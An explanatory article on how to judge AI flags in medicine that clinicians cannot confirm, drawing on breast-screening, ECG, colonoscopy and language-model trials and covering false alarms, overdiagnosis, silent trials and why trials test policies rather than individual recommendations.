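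A woman's other breast provides a useful comparison. Gjesvik, Moshina and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection*, ran the same commercial model on three consecutive screenings of 116,495 Norwegian women. Of these women, 1,265 had a cancer found at the third screening, and another 342 had an *interval cancer*, which appears after a negative screening and before the next one is due. These are the average scores, out of 100, for the cancers found at screening:

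| | Four years before | Two years before | At diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast that developed cancer | 19.2 | 30.8 | 82.7 |
| Same woman's other breast | 9.5 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| Women without cancer | 7.1 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

A woman's two breasts share her age, genes and medical history, so if the AI had detected only her overall risk, it would have scored both about equally. Four years before diagnosis, it scored the breast that later developed cancer twice as high on average, so it was probably responding to something in that breast.

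The averages do not show how few cancers stood out. Four years earlier, half of the breasts that developed a screen-detected cancer had scored below 4. Flagging the women with the top 1% of scores at the first screening would have picked out 73 who later developed cancer and 849 who did not. About 8% of these women developed cancer, compared with 1.4% of the whole group.

Such an early flag is more useful as an estimate of risk than as a finding. Gjesvik and colleagues note that the AI predicted later cancers about as well as existing risk calculators, which rely on facts such as family history. A screening programme can be right to offer a woman closer follow-up even when the radiologist is right that her image shows no cancer.

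### Starting from the cancers or from the flags

Studies that begin with women who got cancer measure how many cancers the AI flagged, but a doctor looking at a flag needs to know how many flags turn out to be cancer. Martiniussen and colleagues began with 281 women whose cancer was found at screening and who had two earlier mammograms. In 220 women, neither AI model gave a top-10% score to both earlier mammograms. The commercial model gave two high scores and also marked the right place four years early in only 26 women (9%).

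Studies of this kind also cannot show whether earlier treatment would have helped the woman, and their results depend on which cancers they include. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 interval cancers from a programme that used three-dimensional mammograms. A different commercial model marked the right place in 16 of them. Radiologists looking back at those 16 saw a clear or at least significant sign in ten and nothing in only one. An earlier version of the model, tested on ordinary mammograms, had correctly marked 37 of 120 high-scoring interval cancers where radiologists could see no sign. The ability to find cancers that radiologists cannot see may therefore vary a great deal between models and types of image.

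Most of the flags, however, were false alarms. The Norwegian data contained 129,385 examinations, so the top 5% of scores came from about 6,470 of them. Doctors found 739 cancers at screening and another 208 between screenings. Even if all 947 had been in the top 5%, they would account for only 15% of the high scores (947 / 6,470). At least 85% of the flags were therefore false alarms for that screening round. In their companion review of high scores, Martiniussen and colleagues reported that the actual share of false alarms was slightly less than 90%.

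This calculation leaves out cancers found at later screenings, some of which would show that an early flag was right. But the companion review shows that many flags stay wrong. It found 252 examinations that both models had scored in the top 5% but that were not followed by cancer for up to six years. These women were included only if they had attended four screenings in a row, so the count does not measure the rate of lasting false alarms.

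When reviewers could compare a flagged mammogram with an earlier one, they rated 56 of 60 false alarms as negative. Without an earlier image, they rated only 35 of 60 as negative and most of the rest as probably benign. Earlier images help because a spot that has looked the same for years is less worrying. Neither model could make that comparison. The reviewers knew that none of these women had cancer, so earlier images might help less in ordinary practice.

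### Overdiagnosis

A flag can also correctly identify a cancer without helping the patient. *Overdiagnosis* is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime, because the tumour grows very slowly or she dies of something else first. A biopsy of such a tumour correctly shows cancer, and the woman may then have surgery or radiotherapy that she does not need. Any study that uses biopsy as its reference standard still counts the flag as a success.

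Nobody can tell which patients are overdiagnosed, because doctors treat nearly all the cancers they find. Researchers can estimate the number only by comparing groups over many years. Suppose AI-supported screening finds 640 cancers among 100,000 women and ordinary screening finds 500 among another 100,000. Both groups then have the same screening for the rest of the study. If the AI only found cancers sooner, the other group's total will catch up as its remaining 140 cancers are diagnosed. If the AI group still has 40 more cancers after 15 years, those 40 were probably overdiagnosed.

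An AI recommendation may be unfamiliar because the system responds to signs too faint for people to see. Such a system may find dangerous tumours earlier, but it may also find more harmless ones. Studies of women who were later diagnosed with cancer cannot separate the two effects, because every woman in them has a confirmed cancer.

### Heart traces flagged despite a normal scan

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity and costs little, but it does not directly show how well the heart pumps. Doctors use an ultrasound scan to measure the *ejection fraction*, the share of blood in the main chamber that each beat pushes out. A healthy heart pushes out at least half.

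*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Attia and colleagues in which an AI detected weak pumping of the heart from ECGs whose abnormalities were too subtle for experts to see. Some flagged patients had normal scans, so their flags looked like false alarms, but they later developed a weak heart at about four times the rate of unflagged patients with normal scans (hazard ratio 4.1, 95% confidence interval 3.3 to 5.0). However, only patients who had another scan could be diagnosed, and doctors were probably more likely to order one for people who seemed ill.

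A later study used a much simpler recording, 15 seconds from a stethoscope with a built-in ECG. Alrumayh, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence analysis of the single-lead ECG predicts long-term clinical outcomes*, followed 1,007 London patients for two years after a routine heart scan. The AI flagged 339 of them, but the scan confirmed a weak heart in only 84. Among the 832 patients whose ejection fraction was normal, those with a flag did worse:

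| Within two years | Flagged (206 patients) | Not flagged (626 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Any major event | 27% | 12% |
| Death from any cause | 20% | 10% |
| Hospital admission for heart failure | 6% | 1% |

The major events were death, heart attack, stroke or a brief warning stroke, and admission for heart failure.

#### Early heart disease or general ill health?

These results could mean that the AI detected heart disease before it was visible on the scan. The AI could also have identified people who were old or generally unwell, and more likely to die for many reasons. Lin and colleagues list other AI models that detect diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia from an ECG. A model trained to find weak hearts may partly respond to signs of these illnesses, since they often accompany heart failure.

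The London study gives some support to both explanations. Before adjustment, flagged patients with a normal scan had major events at 2.5 times the rate of the others. After Alrumayh and colleagues adjusted for age, kidney disease, cancer and other conditions, the ratio fell to 1.7 (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 2.47). General ill health therefore explains part of the difference, and unrecorded illness may explain more. Most of the excess events were deaths from any cause, and heart attacks and strokes were not significantly more common in the flagged group.

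The best evidence of early heart disease in these data is the number of admissions for heart failure, with 13 among the flagged patients and six in the much larger unflagged group. But these numbers are small, and the paper's two statistical tests of the difference contradict each other. The researchers also did not repeat the scans, so they could not see whether the flagged patients' hearts had weakened. Attia and colleagues' result is stronger evidence of early disease because it concerns the condition the AI was trained to find.

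The two explanations would lead a doctor to act differently. If the flag means early heart disease, the patient may need treatment or another scan in a year or two. If it means general frailty, another heart scan may achieve little. Regularly scanning flagged and unflagged patients of similar age and health would help show which explanation is right.

### Silent trials

In a *silent trial*, a hospital runs an AI on live cases but hides the output from the people making decisions. Before the trial starts, the researchers fix the model version and the score at which it flags a patient. For each patient, they record the time, the data available, the AI's output, the doctor's decision, and any later tests, diagnoses or deaths. The AI makes each prediction before anyone knows the outcome, so nobody can adjust the prediction to fit the outcome.

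Cases in which the AI flags a patient whom the doctor clears need the most attention, because usually nobody orders the test that would show who was right. Researchers can follow those patients for events that happen whether or not they are tested, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer did with emergency patients.

Suppose a hospital runs an ECG model on 10,000 patients. Doctors send 1,000 for a scan, and the AI flags 400 of the other 9,000. Over two years, heart failure appears in 20 of the 400 flagged patients (5%) and in 86 of the 8,600 whom neither the doctors nor the AI picked out (1%), so the AI has found a group at five times the risk of the rest. The hospital still does not know how many of the 400 had a weak heart when the AI flagged them. It could find out sooner by offering a scan to 100 randomly chosen flagged patients and 100 randomly chosen unflagged ones. The trial would no longer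 be silent for those patients, but the hospital would have a result within weeks instead of two years.

Hiding the AI's output in a silent trial keeps it from influencing the doctor's judgment or the patient's outcome. Nobody starts treatment because of a warning, so the warning can't prevent the outcome it predicts. For the same reason, the trial can't show whether doctors would believe the AI, whether its false alarms would tire them, or whether earlier treatment would help. Hiding the output also has an ethical limit, because the AI may detect something that could kill a patient within days. Researchers need a rule for when someone must look at such a warning.

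Some studies hide the AI's output only until the doctors have decided. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one such study, ScreenTrustCAD, by Dembrower and colleagues. Radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any examination with an AI score above a preset threshold then went to a consensus meeting, even if no radiologist had selected it. Dembrower and colleagues found that adding the AI this way was better than conventional reading. The design records an independent first judgment, and the patient may still benefit from the AI. But the people at the meeting can dismiss a flag because they see nothing, and resolving the disagreement then takes years of follow-up again.

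### Trials of AI-read heart traces

A randomised trial can show what happens when doctors receive the AI's advice. Researchers randomly assign patients or medical teams to groups with or without the advice, so the two groups should otherwise be alike, including in ways nobody recorded.

In October 2026, Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, combined three trials with 37,467 participants:

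| Setting | Who was randomised | Participants | Time allowed for a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US clinics and hospitals | Care teams | 22,641 | 90 days |
| Taiwanese hospital | Inpatients | 13,631 | 30 days |
| Nigerian maternity clinics | Pregnant women and new mothers | 1,195 | Up to 18 months |

Doctors with the AI newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction 1.36 times as often as doctors without it (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.64), or about one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened. In the American and Taiwanese trials, doctors ordered about the same number of scans with and without the AI (ratio 1.02, 0.96 to 1.09), so those with it seem to have been better at choosing whom to scan. Between 20% and 34% of the flagged patients who had a scan had a low ejection fraction, which means two to four false alarms for each correct flag.

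These trials are good evidence that doctors can use advice they cannot recognise as correct. The doctors could not see the warning signs in the ECG themselves, but a scan is safe and gives a clear answer, so they only had to take the flag seriously enough to order one.

Every woman in the AI group of the Nigerian trial had a scan at the start, so some of the extra diagnoses in that group may be due to the scans and not the AI. That trial is small, however, and all three trials had results in the same direction. Ahmed and colleagues call the certainty of the main result high in their text but rate it low in their summary table. The low rating fits the reasons they give for it, which are that the doctors knew which patients had AI results and that the trials defined the outcome differently.

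The combined results cover only diagnoses, scans and referrals, so they do not show whether patients lived longer or stayed out of hospital. Finding a weak heart sooner should help, because treatment works, but early diagnosis is a surrogate outcome and may not lead to better health. Doctors might also have found some of the extra cases a few months later anyway.

*Augmentation or erosion* describes two colonoscopy trials of an AI that points out growths during the examination. The AI raised the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8% in the first trial and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the second. In the first trial, the gain was concentrated in growths smaller than 10 mm. Neither trial measured whether fewer people later developed or died of bowel cancer.

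### Trials of AI in breast screening

Sweden's MASAI study is the largest completed trial of AI in breast screening. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and it marked suspicious spots for them. Radiologists made the final decisions. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it, and the AI reduced their reading work by 44%.

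*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from the next two years. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show *non-inferiority*, meaning that the AI group's rate was no more than 20% higher, and it did, since the upper end of the confidence interval is an 18% increase. It did not show that AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers, because the difference could easily be due to chance.

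Interval cancers matter because screening failed to catch them and they tend to be more aggressive. Counting them is also a partial test for overdiagnosis. Per 100,000 women, the AI group had about 140 more cancers found at screening but only about 21 fewer interval cancers. The other 119 or so may be cancers that ordinary screening would have found at a later round or that would never have caused harm. The trial data cannot show how many there are of each.

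An expert panel writing in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* is more hopeful, noting that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, "suggesting a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis". This is a reasonable argument against one form of overdiagnosis, the detection of very early growths that have not invaded nearby tissue. But invasive tumours can also grow slowly, so finding a small one that has not spread could be either a timely diagnosis or an unnecessary one. *Augmentation or erosion* points out that MASAI was not designed to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

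The trial's sensitivity figures need similar care. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, which sounds like direct proof that the AI group missed fewer cancers. In a screening trial, however, researchers calculate it as

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With the AI, sensitivity is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the number of interval cancers had not fallen, sensitivity would still have been 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78.4%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the extra cancers found, and that part would be just as large if all of them were overdiagnosed.

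Larger trials will help, and England began one in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). But if the true difference in interval cancers is as small as the one observed in MASAI, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

MASAI also provides little evidence about unfamiliar flags. The radiologists saw the AI's marks and could dismiss them. The extra cancers were ones they agreed to investigate, so they might also have dismissed some faint early signs like those in the Norwegian study.

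### MRI for women whom only the AI flagged

The Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI tested those flags directly. It invited women whom radiologists had cleared but whose mammograms were in the top 6.9% of AI risk scores, so the AI and the radiologists disagreed about every participant. The trial then randomly selected which participants received a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan. Gudmundsson (2026) explains in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* that MRI finds more tumours than mammography but takes too many resources to offer to everyone.

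*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports the main result for 1,315 women after 27 months. The researchers counted early detection failures, meaning interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 mm, and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. There were 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 without it, so doctors would need to scan about 47 flagged women to prevent one failure.

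The rates correspond to only about three failures in the MRI group and 18 in the group without MRI. By a rough calculation, the true rate without MRI could be from 1.6 to 18 times the rate with it. The benefit is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

The results in the group without MRI also show that the AI had picked out women at high risk. MRI reduced interval cancers by 19.4 per 1,000, so the group without it must have had at least 19.4 per 1,000. The usual rate in MASAI was 1.76 per 1,000. The two trials differed in length and in who took part, but those differences do not easily explain a tenfold gap. A radiologist looking at one of these mammograms would have had little reason to suspect anything.

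The trial did not give MRI to women with low AI scores, so it does not show how much better the AI's choice is than another way of choosing. The researchers compare their result with the Dutch DENSE trial, which offered MRI to women with very dense breasts and reduced interval cancers by 4.1 per 1,000. The comparison favours the AI, but the trials took place in different countries and years. The count of early detection failures also ignores overdiagnosis, so it does not count against MRI when MRI finds a small tumour that would never have harmed the woman.

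### A trial of language-model advice

Language models give advice on open-ended questions, such as what is wrong with a patient who has several vague symptoms. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a trial in which some physicians had access to GPT-4 while working through written cases and others did not. Those with access scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

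The trial tested the effect of having access to advice, not the effect of the advice itself. Some physicians may have rejected correct suggestions, asked poor questions or ignored the tool. Whatever the reason, they missed most of what the model could have contributed. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but correct advice from a more capable model is not necessarily easier to recognise.

In another trial in the same review, physicians made the opposite mistake and were misled by a model's wrong advice, even though they had been trained in the use of AI. But in the randomised experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning made radiologists more accurate. This experiment also used past cases, so none of these trials shows how language-model advice affects patients' health.

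### Why a trial tests a policy and not a recommendation

ScreenTrustMRI suggests that offering MRI to 1,000 flagged women prevents about 21 early detection failures, but it cannot identify which women benefit. The other 979 or so get an extra scan that changes nothing by this measure, and some may have a false alarm or an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor can therefore tell a flagged woman that the policy is worth following, but not that the AI is right about her.

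A policy can do well overall while part of its advice is harmful. Suppose an AI recommends a drug to 1,000 patients. The drug prevents 45 deaths among 900 of them but causes ten among the other 100, who have a rare condition. The trial would show 35 fewer deaths, and the hospital might adopt the system for everyone. Researchers could analyze the patients with the rare condition separately, but with only 50 of them in each arm of a trial, chance could easily hide the harm.

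The result is also specific to the whole policy tested, which in the MRI trial included the model, the 6.9% cut-off and the scan that followed. If a hospital flagged the top 20% instead, the added women would have lower risk, and more of them would need a scan for each failure prevented. A new version of the model might flag different women. Doctors' performance can also change. *Augmentation or erosion* cites a before-and-after study of doctors who had got used to AI in colonoscopy. They found adenomas in 22.4% of patients when working without it, down from 28.4% before they began using AI. If the AI caused that drop, doctors may become worse at checking its advice after a trial has ended.

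A trial is most informative about unfamiliar advice when it randomises only the cases in which the doctor and the AI disagree. Most trials also include the far more common cases in which they agree, which dilutes any effect. A hospital with an ECG model could take patients whom the AI flagged but the doctor did not plan to scan, offer a scan to a random half, and follow both halves for admissions and deaths.
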